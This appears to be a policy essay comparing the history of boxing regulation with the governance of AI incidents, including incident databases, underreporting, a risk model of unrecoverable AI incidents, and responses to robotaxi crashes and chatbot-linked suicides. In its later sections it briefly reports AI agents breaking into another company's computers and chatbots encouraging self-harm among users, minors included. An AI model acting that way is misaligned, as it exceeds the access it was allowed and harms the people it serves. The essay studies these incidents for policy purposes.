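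Promoters have also moved whole shows to avoid insurance costs. In 2013 Magomed Abdusalamov suffered a severe brain injury in a fight at Madison Square Garden in New York, and went to hospital by taxi. He survived with permanent disabilities, and the state paid his family $22 million to settle their lawsuit. In 2016 New York began requiring promoters to insure every boxer for $1 million against life-threatening brain injury. Small promoters said they could not afford the premiums, and several took their shows out of New York. The rule was a reasonable response to the injury, but boxers who followed those promoters lost its protection.

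Boxers can also get around a national regulator by getting a licence abroad. The British Boxing Board of Control withdrew Derek Chisora's licence in 2012 after he brawled with David Haye, who had no British licence either. Luxembourg's boxing federation licensed them both, and they fought in a London football stadium that July.

These cases show that some commissions do refuse. Nevada could turn Tyson away because it had a steady supply of other big fights. A state that hosts one major fight in ten years would find it much harder to refuse.

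### Title fees and rankings

A sanctioning body collects its fee only if a title fight takes place, so it has a reason to approve challengers and keep champions busy. It also has leverage over commissions, because it can withdraw its title from a fight. In 2001 a sanctioning body and a state commission agreed to share the choice of officials for a nationally televised championship. Less than five minutes before the start, the sanctioning body threatened to withdraw its title unless the commission replaced one of its judges, and the commission gave in. The president of the Association of Boxing Commissions told the Senate that this might have compromised the result.

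Rankings affect safety because they are used to decide who is fit to fight a champion. GAO cites a task force of state attorneys general, which found that boxers linked to certain promoters could rank highly regardless of ability. The task force gave the example of Duk Koo Kim, whom the WBA rated a top contender although he was supposedly not among South Korea's best 40 fighters. That claim about Kim is hard to believe, since he had won a regional title earlier in 1982 and gave Ray Mancini a hard fight. The general complaint that rankings didn't depend on ability has better support. In 1999 federal prosecutors charged Bob Lee, the IBF's president, with taking bribes to influence rankings. Arum testified that he had paid $100,000 to get a George Foreman title fight approved. The jury acquitted Lee of most charges, including racketeering, but convicted him of money laundering and tax offences,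 and he received a 22-month sentence.

Organised crime used the same control over title fights in the 1950s. Frankie Carbo, a gangster, secretly managed boxers through other people, and a boxer who wanted a title often had to accept Carbo's terms. Jake LaMotta told Kefauver's committee in 1960 that he had deliberately lost to Billy Fox at Madison Square Garden in 1947 in return for a chance at the middleweight title. New York's commission had investigated the fight at the time, but it accepted LaMotta's story that he had been injured and punished him for hiding the injury. Federal prosecutors, who had stronger powers than the commission and did not have to worry about driving fights away, sent Carbo to prison for extortion in 1961.

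### The acts of 1996 and 2000

Congress aimed part of the Professional Boxing Safety Act of 1996 at jurisdiction shopping. Boxers must register with a commission, and commissions must honour one another's suspensions. A state without a commission can host a fight only if another commission supervises it, which closed the loophole that Quarry had used.

The suspension rule covered only boxers whom a commission had suspended for a recent knockout, a run of defeats or a medical reason. In 2002 the Association's president told the Senate that some boxers under suspension for falsifying documents or for misconduct had obtained a licence in another state.

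The Muhammad Ali Act of 2000 requires promoters to disclose what they earn from a fight, limits some of the rights they can demand over a boxer's future fights, and bars them from having a financial interest in a boxer's management. It also requires sanctioning bodies to publish their ranking criteria. The commissions do most of the daily work under both acts. The FBI can investigate violations, federal prosecutors can bring charges, and states and boxers can sue.

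### What GAO found in 2003

GAO visited eight state and two tribal commissions, which had overseen 383 of the 777 events in 2001, and searched their files for evidence that they had followed ten requirements of federal law. It counted a commission's records as reliable if they showed compliance at least 75% of the time. The table shows how many commissions fell short on each requirement.

| Federal requirement | Commissions that fell short, out of 10 | Explanations they gave |
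|---|---|---|
| Medical examination before the fight | None | |
| Registration of boxers | None (2 for certifying referees and judges) | Purged files; computer problems |
| Disclosure of purses and payments to promoters | None (2 for payments to judges) | State law did not require it |
| Protection against mismatches | 1 | The commission checked but kept no record |
| Minimum contract terms | 3 | Missing contracts; legal advice not to require them |
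| Health insurance during the fight | 3 | A clerical mistake; annual policies kept elsewhere |
| Honouring other states' suspensions | At least 3 | Officials checked the list but kept no record |
| Review of medical information | At least 4 | Privacy and fear of lawsuits |
| Doctor and emergency equipment at the fight | 6 | Always present but not recorded |
| No conflicts of interest | 9 on each half of the rule | Unaware of the rule; no problems seen |

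The Miccosukee tribe's commission had records documenting the rule on conflicts of interest for boxers and promoters, and Pennsylvania's had them for commission members, but no commission had both. The usual summary, that two commissions reliably documented the rule, therefore overstates their records.

A missing record doesn't prove that no ambulance was present, because the act did not require commissions to keep this paperwork and GAO did not independently check whether they had followed the rules. GAO also warned that the ten commissions did not represent the others. The finding on conflicts of interest is more serious than poor filing, because officials in Michigan and Missouri and at the Mohegan Sun casino in Connecticut did not know that federal law had a rule on such conflicts. The head of Missouri's office was also the president of the Association of Boxing Commissions.

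Federal enforcement was weaker still. GAO found no prosecutions under the boxing acts between 1996 and 2002. The Justice Department said that no law enforcement agency had referred a case to it, and that its prosecutors mostly pursued felonies, while violations of the acts were misdemeanours. The Association said it had made two referrals. One, about the WBA's ranking of a boxer, ended when the WBA sent prosecutors its criteria. The other was about professional fights held in Arkansas bars without the commission's supervision, and the Association never received an answer.

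The Federal Trade Commission had even less to do. It had to make sanctioning bodies' information available to the public, but it had no duty to check whether that information was true.

Lee's conviction came in the middle of those years, so federal prosecutors were willing to pursue corruption in boxing when they could use felony laws. The boxing acts gave them little reason to pursue smaller cases.

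### Capture or lack of money

A commission with three employees and no travel budget would enforce the rules badly even if the industry had not captured it. An underfunded commission should struggle most with expensive tasks, whoever benefits from them, whereas a captured one should fail mainly on rules that promoters or sanctioning bodies dislike, even when those rules are cheap to enforce.

GAO's results don't clearly fit either pattern. All ten commissions could document medical examinations, which cost promoters money. Hardly any could document the absence of conflicts of interest, which takes little more than a signed form. This looks like regulatory capture, but ignorance of the rule explains part of it. Nevada and California, two of the three busiest states, lacked reliable records of doctors and ambulances. The Mohegan Sun commission had them, although it oversaw only seven events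 that year and had the most obvious conflict of interest, because the events were at the tribe's own casino.

Lack of money better explains what the commissions never tried to do. GAO identified 15 protections that boxers needed, and the federal acts covered ten of them, nine only in part. Commissions mostly said that the rest would cost too much. Only California monitored training injuries, for example. Missouri had three officials for 40 events, and the Miccosukee commission said it could not send people to gyms around the country. A commission can also lack money because its government chose to spend it elsewhere. Pennsylvania had once tried to start a fund for boxers from its budget surplus, but the state spent the money on other things.

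The two causes overlap when a commission requires only what promoters can afford. Florida did not require medical reports after fights because neither the state nor its small promoters could afford the doctors. Many of those promoters already struggled to pay for the examination before a fight. A commission may sincerely believe that such limits keep the sport alive, but they make a boxer's medical care depend on the promoter's budget.

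These problems need different remedies. More staff would help Missouri and might have caught the missing records in Indiana. But more staff or money would not have stopped the sanctioning body from having a judge removed in 2001, because that commission was afraid of losing a title fight. Only a national regulator can stop a promoter from moving a fight to another state, and even a national regulator can't stop him from taking it abroad.

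### McCain's boxing administration

Senator John McCain, who had asked for GAO's review, wanted a regulator of that kind. In March 2003 the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chaired, approved his bill for a United States Boxing Administration within the Department of Labor. The agency would have licensed boxers, managers, promoters and sanctioning bodies, set minimum safety standards and kept a national register of medical records and suspensions. It would also have had the power to investigate misconduct and revoke licences.

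Some of the Association's member commissions welcomed federal help, others saw it as interference, and several worried about the cost of new tests. Missouri's administrator asked who would enforce new federal rules when nobody enforced the existing ones, a problem that supported the case for McCain's bill.

The Senate passed versions of a bill for a national boxing commission in 2004 and 2005, but the House voted one down by 233 to 190 in November 2005. Senator John McCain kept trying for years without success. In March 2026, the House passed the Muhammad Ali American Boxing Revival Act, which Congressman Brian Jack's office called the first boxing legislation to pass the chamber in 26 years (*Congressman Brian Jack's Bipartisan Muhammad Ali American Boxing Revival Act*, 2026).

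### What the act of 2026 allows and requires

The new act takes almost the opposite approach to McCain's. It creates no new regulator and relies on private companies that accept extra duties in return for more freedom. Its main backer is the UFC, the mixed martial arts promoter (Front Office Sports, *UFC-Backed Boxing Bill Passes House With Bipartisan Support*, 2026). The UFC's parent company, TKO, is a partner in Zuffa Boxing, the promoter most likely to become the first unified boxing organisation.

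The journalist Jason Cruz reported that the Senate passed the bill by 100 to 0 on 19 November, but the House called its copy of the text the "Senate UC version", which suggests that senators agreed by unanimous consent without a roll call. No senator objected in either case. Goldberg (2026) reported in *The House Passed the Ali Revival Act by Voice Vote* that the House accepted the Senate's changes on 30 November after at most 40 minutes of debate and recorded no individual votes. President Trump signed the act three days later.

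The provisions below come from the U.S. Senate's July text. Some may have changed before the final vote, because the Commerce Committee adopted a substitute and four further amendments in September (Cordero, 2026, *U.S. Senate Committee approves boxing reforms*).

If a unified boxing organisation meets the conditions in the July text, the law treats it as complying with the whole federal boxing act. One company can therefore both promote fights and award titles, because it no longer has to satisfy the Ali Act's separate rules for promoters and sanctioning bodies.

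The bill also raises the minimum standards for every professional fight, including those of ordinary promoters:

- A boxer needs a full physical, blood tests, an eye examination, a heart test and a brain examination within the previous year, and tests for HIV and hepatitis within six months.
- Each boxer must have at least $50,000 of medical cover for injuries in the fight and $15,000 of cover for accidental death. The boxer doesn't pay the premium, but may have to pay the deductible, the first part of a medical bill.
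- An ambulance must be present as well as medical staff, whereas the 1996 act accepted either. Ringside doctors will need a special certificate after two years.
- The minimum of $200 a round applies to every boxer.
- Commissions must arrange drug tests for title fights and random tests for others.

The brain examination must include a scan only for boxers aged 40 or over. A younger boxer can see a neurologist instead, and the same choice applies when a unified boxing organisation checks him after a knockout. This falls short of the compulsory scan that Baird and colleagues recommended.

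Besides meeting these minimums and providing the second ambulance and second doctor, a unified boxing organisation must insure its boxers against injuries in training and give each one a medical coordinator. GAO had identified the lack of training insurance as a gap, and it matters because boxers spend much more time in the gym than in fights. An independent laboratory or agency must test at least half of the boxers at each event for drugs. The organisation must offer each boxer a fight every six months or pay him ten times his minimum for a round, which could come to as little as $2,000. No contract may last more than six years, or three if it is the boxer's first. These limits on contract length also apply to ordinary promoters.

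### The case for one owner

Supporters of the act think boxers get poor care because the sport has too many small businesses. Florida's promoters struggled to pay for a doctor, and a state that demanded more would have lost their shows. A company that stages dozens of events a year can spread the cost of doctors, scans and insurance across all of them. It also expects to profit from a boxer for years, so it loses money if he suffers a serious injury. A small promoter who hires an opponent for a single night would lose much less.

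A single owner is also easier to hold responsible, because one company has arranged the match, hired the extra doctor and bought the insurance, and it has assets that an injured boxer can claim. Even where a weak commission asks for very little, a rich company can pay for more than the legal minimum. The best precedent is NASCAR, which required head restraints without an act of Congress.

The Senate Commerce Committee emphasises that the new system is voluntary and that traditional promoters can continue beside it. In a statement published by the committee (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), Nick Khan, a TKO board member, called the bill a step towards a "safer, more equitable future" for boxing. Congressman Brian Jack, who introduced the bill, told ESPN he hoped many such organisations would flourish. Competition between them would give boxers some protection, because a company with a bad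 safety record might lose its best fighters to a rival.

Khan's company stands to gain from the act, but commissions with no stake in the UFC told GAO much the same thing about small promoters. The argument for combining the safety rules with the new business model is weaker, because Congress could have required a second ambulance at every title fight without letting promoters rank their own boxers. The reason for combining them is political, as this bill had the backing of a powerful company, which McCain's bill lacked.

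### The promoter as judge of its own fights

Under the older system, a champion who fell out with his promoter could, in principle, keep his belt and sell his next fight to somebody else. In a unified boxing organisation, the company that pays the boxer also ranks him, chooses his opponent and owns the title. It also pays for his medical coordinator and one of the ringside doctors. A boxer who reports a headache or refuses a dangerous opponent therefore risks displeasing the one company that holds all these powers.

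The promoter Oscar De La Hoya, a former champion, called the bill "a fundamental shift in power", according to KFBK News Radio's *Boxing Split On Muhammad Ali Bill* (2026). He competes with Zuffa Boxing, so he has an interest in stopping the bill. Still, the July text supports part of his complaint. Its conditions include a ban on company officials managing the boxers and on charging boxers for rankings, but they leave out the federal duty to tell a boxer how much the promoter earns from his fight. The company only has to follow the host state's disclosure rules for promoters, which may be weaker. It is harder for a boxer to negotiate his pay if he doesn't know what his fight is worth.

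The act removes rules specific to boxing that would have blocked the UFC's model from the start. The same journalist overstated this in Cruz (2026), *Ali Revival Act passes House vote, heads to President Trump*, by describing the act as an antitrust exemption for Zuffa Boxing. The July text doesn't mention antitrust law, and boxers could still bring the sort of lawsuit that UFC fighters have brought over their pay.

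His other complaint is that nobody consulted small promoters about the cost of the new minimums. *Cruz Signals Support for UBO Framework, Announces Forthcoming Senate Version*, in *Boxing Insider*, lists the four witnesses at the Senate hearing: De La Hoya, Khan, the president of the Association of Boxing Commissions and the boxer Nico Ali Walsh, Muhammad Ali's grandson. At $200 a round, a four-round fight now costs a promoter at least $1,600 in purses. A card of eight such fights costs $12,800 before any doctor, scan or insurance premium. In 2003 Indiana's commissioner said that most boxers earned no more than a few hundred dollars a fight, so the minimum would raise pay for many of them. A company like Zuffa Boxing could easily pay it, but its smallest competitors would struggle to. The minimum therefore helps to keep rivals out, an effect of regulation that Stigler described, though that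 doesn't make it bad for boxers.

Ali Walsh opposed the bill at that hearing and later changed his mind. Senator Ted Cruz, its sponsor, said that Ali Walsh's advice led to stronger protections. Cruz (2026) reported instead, in *After markup session, Muhammad Ali American Boxing Revival Act moves to Senate*, that the committee had changed nothing. Cordero's account is more convincing because it lists the amendments by number, but they may not be the changes Ali Walsh asked for.

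The act also leaves the old incentive in place. State commissions keep their power over a unified boxing organisation's fights and can add rules that don't conflict with the act. But a company that brings a state ten events a year has more leverage than a promoter who brings one, because a commission that refused it a licence would risk losing the ticket taxes from all ten.

An earlier version of the bill would have helped expose weak commissions. The House text of March 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), declared that uneven standards had allowed fights that a stricter commission would have refused, and that boxers had died or suffered serious injuries as a result. It urged the Association to publish model rules and an annual report card on how well each commission followed them. The July text left out the declaration and the report card. It also left out a rule limiting each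 organisation to one title per weight class, which would have reduced the number of belts and therefore title fees.

Enforcement still depends on the bodies that GAO examined. Breaking the conditions is a misdemeanour, and federal prosecutors had told GAO that they seldom pursued such offences. The company must send its ranking rules to the Federal Trade Commission or post them on its own website. The Commission's job is again to make the information public. Congressman Joe Courtney of Connecticut promised during the House debate that, once Democrats took control of the House in January, his committee would watch how the rules worked. The July text applies the rules to fights from 1 June 2027, 180 days after the signing, and gives the commissions no money to prepare.

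## How far AI incidents resemble deaths in the ring

Boxing's history is a guide to AI only as far as AI incidents resemble deaths in the ring. A ring death is easy to recognise, because a boxer collapses during or soon after a public event and a doctor can usually say why. Yet the main list of ring deaths took decades of searching through old newspapers and still contains errors. AI incidents are harder to count, and the gaps in the record affect every comparison with ring deaths.

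### What counts as an AI incident

Two public databases supply most of the figures. Volunteers send press reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them into incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editors record what their sources allege and do not rule on whether it is true. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

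The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI models to sort news stories. It counts an event as an incident only if harm has occurred, and as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD classed a warning about AI and job losses as a hazard, for example.

In spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). By about the end of September the OECD's total for incidents and hazards was around 17,991. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two sources with a third, dropped OECD reports in which no harm had occurred and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016.

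Incident totals depend heavily on the counting rules. The OECD's software can treat articles about one event as separate events if they appear more than four days apart. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases remained. The AI Incident Database has one entry for more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake, but two entries for two delivery robots that hit Chicago bus shelters in the same week.

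Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found similar disagreements in the law. The EU's AI Act covers a "serious incident" only once harm has occurred, while California's law also covers one kind of deception by a model if it raises the risk of catastrophe, even without harm. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation has clear definitions, but nobody has settled what artificial intelligence is, so the database's editors keep adding rules as new cases arise.

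A rising count of incidents does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. The AI Incident Database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, up from 108 between November and January. But Atherton (2026) warned in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating clusters of incidents as a measure of frequency. One cluster came from Kosovo because he had noticed fake election videos there and then searched back through the local press.

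### Harm that nobody reports

An incident enters a database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part and records it. The record must then reach someone who publishes it, and the database's editors or software must find the report and accept it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the losses at each step multiply.

Driverless cars offer the best check on the result, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for late press coverage raised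 it only to 0.20. Many of the compulsory reports presumably concern minor bumps that no journalist would cover, so the database may still catch most serious crashes, but it cannot show whether driverless cars are becoming safer.

Companies seldom report AI incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings that companies must make to the American securities regulator, and found that companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). But those filings are meant to inform investors, and a single failure rarely matters to investors in a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent. The low rate therefore suggests that investor law is a poor way to learn about AI incidents, more than it suggests that companies are breaking that law.

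In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) checked 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 against existing legal duties. They found no public sign of a report in 82.9% of the cases where the EU's duty to report serious incidents seemed to apply. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered 456 of the 480.

These numbers don't show how often companies broke the law. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, after many of the incidents had happened, and reports under the act go to the authorities, not to the public. The researchers also judged compliance largely by searching press reports for keywords. They found that companies that discovered an incident themselves complied far more often with the duty to monitor their systems, but the finding is partly circular, because they counted self-discovery as a sign of monitoring.

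Many places have no rule requiring serious AI incidents to be reported. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 records on the reporting of serious incidents, and according to 78 of them, no such rule exists.

### Visibility

A driverless-car crash is the AI incident most like a death in the ring, because it happens in public and everyone can see whose car it was. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of recorded incidents rose sharply after the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and again after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Each time, the number returned to its usual level within six to twelve months. Attention to boxing faded in a similar way after Kim's death.

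Most harm from chatbots happens in private. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged American users, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. In the OECD's monitor of press reports, they could confirm one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The estimate is rough, because it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and a bad answer usually doesn't lead to a death. But even if it is ten times too high, press reports include almost none of the behaviour a regulator would want to know about.

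Slow harm is even less visible. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion by it rarely produces a reportable event. Dementia in retired boxers went largely unnoticed for the same reason.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call such harms "standing conditions" and suggest treating them as banks treat fraud. A bank expects some losses every month and raises the alarm when they exceed a set limit. To use this method, AI companies would have to agree on what to count and share the figures. The yearly count of football deaths worked in a similar way.

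Even visible AI incidents may come to shock people less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the press will cover individual failures less as AI becomes routine.

### Tracing the cause

Kim's surgeon could attribute the fatal bleeding to a single punch. Some AI incidents have nearly as clear a cause. In April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway, and there was no human driver to share the blame.

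Atherton's list also includes an American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026. The deaths were obvious, but the role of an AI targeting system has only been reported, not confirmed. An investigation could in principle determine that role, though the military would hold the evidence.

The facts of a chatbot case may not be enough to show whether the chatbot caused the harm. Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria for escalating AI incidents to international authorities, using ten incidents. They found that they could not tell from any single conversation whether psychological harm would have occurred without the AI. Someone who dies after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot may have been ill before the first one. The criteria identified such harm only when the researchers grouped many similar cases and judged them together, which neither the EU's act nor California's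 provides for.

A developer can also see a possible cause of harm without learning whether any harm followed. A company may notice that its model has helped someone plan a biological weapon, for example, but never find out what that person did next. If the law required a report only after someone was hurt, the report would come after the most useful time to act.

Finding a responsible organisation is another difficulty. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents, of which 3,828 were deliberate misuse. In 1,706 of the misuse cases, nobody has named an organisation that supplied or used the system. A boxing death always involves a promoter and usually a commission. Uber suspended its driverless tests after the 2018 death, but Abraham and colleagues observe that nobody can recall deepfake software once thousands of anonymous people have copied it.

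### Who is hurt

Boxers agree to be hit, but many people harmed by AI have not agreed to the risk. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video, and found that most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. The clearest examples are people whose photographs others turn into sexual images. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, according to a figure that Gomez and colleagues cite.

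The pattern does not hold for every kind of AI. Li and colleagues mention an earlier, broader analysis of 639 AI incidents, in which the person harmed was usually the one using the system. A robotaxi passenger is closer to a boxer because he chose to get in, but unlike a boxer he did not expect anyone to hurt him. An 11-year-old talking to a chatbot has hardly consented to the risk of harm.

This difference could make legislators act sooner on AI than they did on boxing. Defenders of boxing could say after a death that the boxer knew the risk, but nobody can say that of a schoolgirl whose classmates faked a nude picture of her. Parents can also imagine the same thing happening to their own children, while few voters expect to box professionally.

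But harm to bystanders may do the company little harm. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had told investors about the kind of risk behind each incident. Companies had done so for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, which tend to hurt the company too, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A boxing promoter similarly has little incentive to prevent the death of an unknown opponent.

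### The largest possible loss

A boxing match can kill two people. However bad the night, the sport, its regulators and the public survive to change the rules.

Nearly all recorded AI incidents are limited too. Typical entries are a fraud, a fake image or a false quotation in a court filing. But the same software runs in many places at once, so one flaw can do damage in all of them. After an accident in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise had to recall the software in all 950 of its vehicles. One update can also correct every car, whereas no rule can improve every boxer's defence overnight. In October 2026 the OECD's monitor listed an incident in which AI systems discovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. An attacker who found the flaws first could have targeted websites in many countries on the same day.

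No AI incident so far has done damage that society could not recover from. People who fear such an incident rely on forecasts and on the argument that nobody learns from a disaster that happens only once. The record of small incidents can't confirm or refute either. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a simple insurance model in which accidents arrive at random and each causes a loss drawn from the same range. Three centuries of ring deaths have shown the whole range for boxing, but ten years of AI incidents may not include the worst loss that AI can cause.

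### How fast the activity changes

Congress passed a boxing safety law in 1996, 14 years after Kim's death, and the law still fitted the sport because boxing had changed little. Title fights were three rounds shorter than in 1982 but otherwise much the same. Even the large drop in the length of boxers' careers took most of a century.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly American users of chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. On difficult test conversations about suicide, OpenAI's default model gave a poor answer about 60% of the time until July 2025 and about 8% by the end of the year. A law that took 14 years to pass would deal with systems that nobody had used for a decade. Fast change can solve a problem before a legislature acts, but the same estimates show total harm still growing, because use grew faster than the answers improved.

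Some kinds of AI harm change more slowly than others. Driverless cars have not settled into a persistently high rate of incidents after ten years, although companies now run roughly a hundred times as many cars as at the start. Incidents per mile in California seem to have fallen between late 2020 and late 2024, though Abraham and colleagues had too little data to rule out chance. By contrast, they found that the risk from deepfakes, adjusted for press attention and the spread of the tools, stayed low for five years, jumped in March 2022 and did not return to its old level in the next 43 months.

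### Whether the warnings come first

One calculation can cover the last two differences, the size of the worst loss and the pace of change. Suppose that serious but recoverable AI incidents occur at random at an average rate of *a* per year, and unrecoverable ones at a rate of *b* per year. Suppose also that a legislature acts only after *k* recoverable incidents, and then takes *d* years to pass a law.

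The chance that the next incident is recoverable is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Because the arrivals are random, earlier incidents don't affect later ones, so the chance that *k* recoverable incidents come first is that fraction multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that nothing unrecoverable then happens during the delay is *e* to the power of −*bd*, where *e* is about 2.718. Multiplying the two results gives the chance that the law arrives in time:

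(*a*/(*a* + *b*))^*k* × *e*^(−*bd*)

If on average there is one recoverable incident a year and one unrecoverable incident every 20 years, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.05. These rates are illustrative, since nobody can measure *b* from an event that has never happened. If the legislature needs only one recoverable incident to act, the chance that it comes before an unrecoverable one is 0.95. If the legislature needs five, the chance that all five come first is 0.78.

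How long a legislature takes to act can matter more than how many warnings it waits for. A delay of 14 years, the time between Kim's death and the federal act, would multiply its chance of acting in time by 0.50. A one-month delay, a little longer than the WBC took to announce its 12-round limit, would multiply it by 0.996. A legislature that responds to the first warning but takes 14 years to act has a 47% chance of acting in time, compared with 78% for one that waits for five warnings and then acts within a month.

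For boxing *b* is zero, because no ring death can prevent a later reform. Both parts of the formula then equal 1, however many deaths the authorities wait for and however slowly they act. Boxers die because of the delay, but the authorities can still pass the law. This is the main reason boxing's record cannot show that waiting is safe for AI.

People who disagree about waiting often disagree about *b*. The table shows how the chance of getting through the delay changes with it.

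| Yearly rate of an unrecoverable incident | Chance of getting through a one-month delay | Chance of getting through a 14-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Above 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 0.025 | 0.998 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.996 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 at first, doubling every five years | 0.996 | 0.12 |

Someone who estimates the rate at one in a thousand loses very little by waiting 14 years. The last row is for people who think the danger grows with AI's capability. That assumption hardly changes the one-month result but cuts the 14-year result from 0.50 to 0.12, because most of the risk falls in the later years.

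The formula also assumes that incidents don't change anyone's behaviour. If the first one made developers careful enough to halve *b*, from 0.05 to 0.025, the chance of surviving a 14-year delay would be 70%. But an incident could also raise *b*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which a limited disaster can make competitors hurry, depending on how they rate themselves against their rivals, unless it leads to something that changes their incentives, such as liability for the damage. If the first incident doubled *b* to 0.1, the chance would fall to 25%.

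Developers might also misdirect their care, preventing half of the small accidents, which are embarrassing and easy to study, and doing nothing about the large one. Then *a* falls to 0.5 while *b* stays at 0.05, and the chance of seeing five warnings first drops from 0.78 to 0.62. The public record would look better in those years, and a legislature waiting for incidents would have fewer reasons to act.

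## What AI incidents have led to so far

In October 2023 a driverless car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and 22 days later California suspended the operator's permits. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and by early December Congress had passed no law in response. The responses differed mostly because of the powers officials already held when the news broke.

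### Driverless cars

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency was watching a television programme on her phone.

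Uber's move to Arizona was much like jurisdiction shopping. In December 2016, California cancelled the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a test permit. Uber then sent the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed the company. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. The employee later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

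National rules came much more slowly. The Safety Board recommended compulsory safety assessments for companies that test driverless cars, but the federal road-safety regulator kept them voluntary. In June 2021, more than three years after the crash, the regulator used its existing powers to order companies to report collisions. Herzberg's death may even have hindered legislation in Congress. A bill to bring driverless cars to market faster had passed the House in 2017, but it failed in the Senate, where opponents could now cite her death.

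In the Cruise case, a human driver struck a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not at first shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed that. On 26 October Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in every other state, although no other state had ordered it to.

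Cruise's fines were small: $112,500 to a state commission, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt the company far more. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the company's robotaxis in December 2024.

California could act quickly because it had passed a law on driverless cars in 2012, before any had killed anyone. That supports the argument that governments should prepare for such incidents. It also helped that video showed what had gone wrong and that one company clearly owned the car.

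### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is a program that acts as a friend or partner. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after talking for months with a character on the service Character.AI. Few people heard about his death until October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The companies denied responsibility. Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

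Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in California in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, nearly 20 months after Setzer's death but less than a year after his mother sued. Adam Raine died while the legislature was considering the bill, as the boxer Jimmy Garcia had died while Congress was considering the federal boxing act.

Since 1 January 2026, companies offering companion chatbots in California have had to:

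- tell users that they are talking to a machine, if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- follow a published procedure for conversations about suicide, which must include referral to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break;
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images away from those minors.

Yearly reports to the state's suicide-prevention office begin in July 2027. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the attorney general does not have to find every case.

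Legislators weakened SB 243 before it passed by removing compulsory outside audits, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm. He said it might amount to a total ban on minors using such tools. Technology trade groups had lobbied against the stricter bill.

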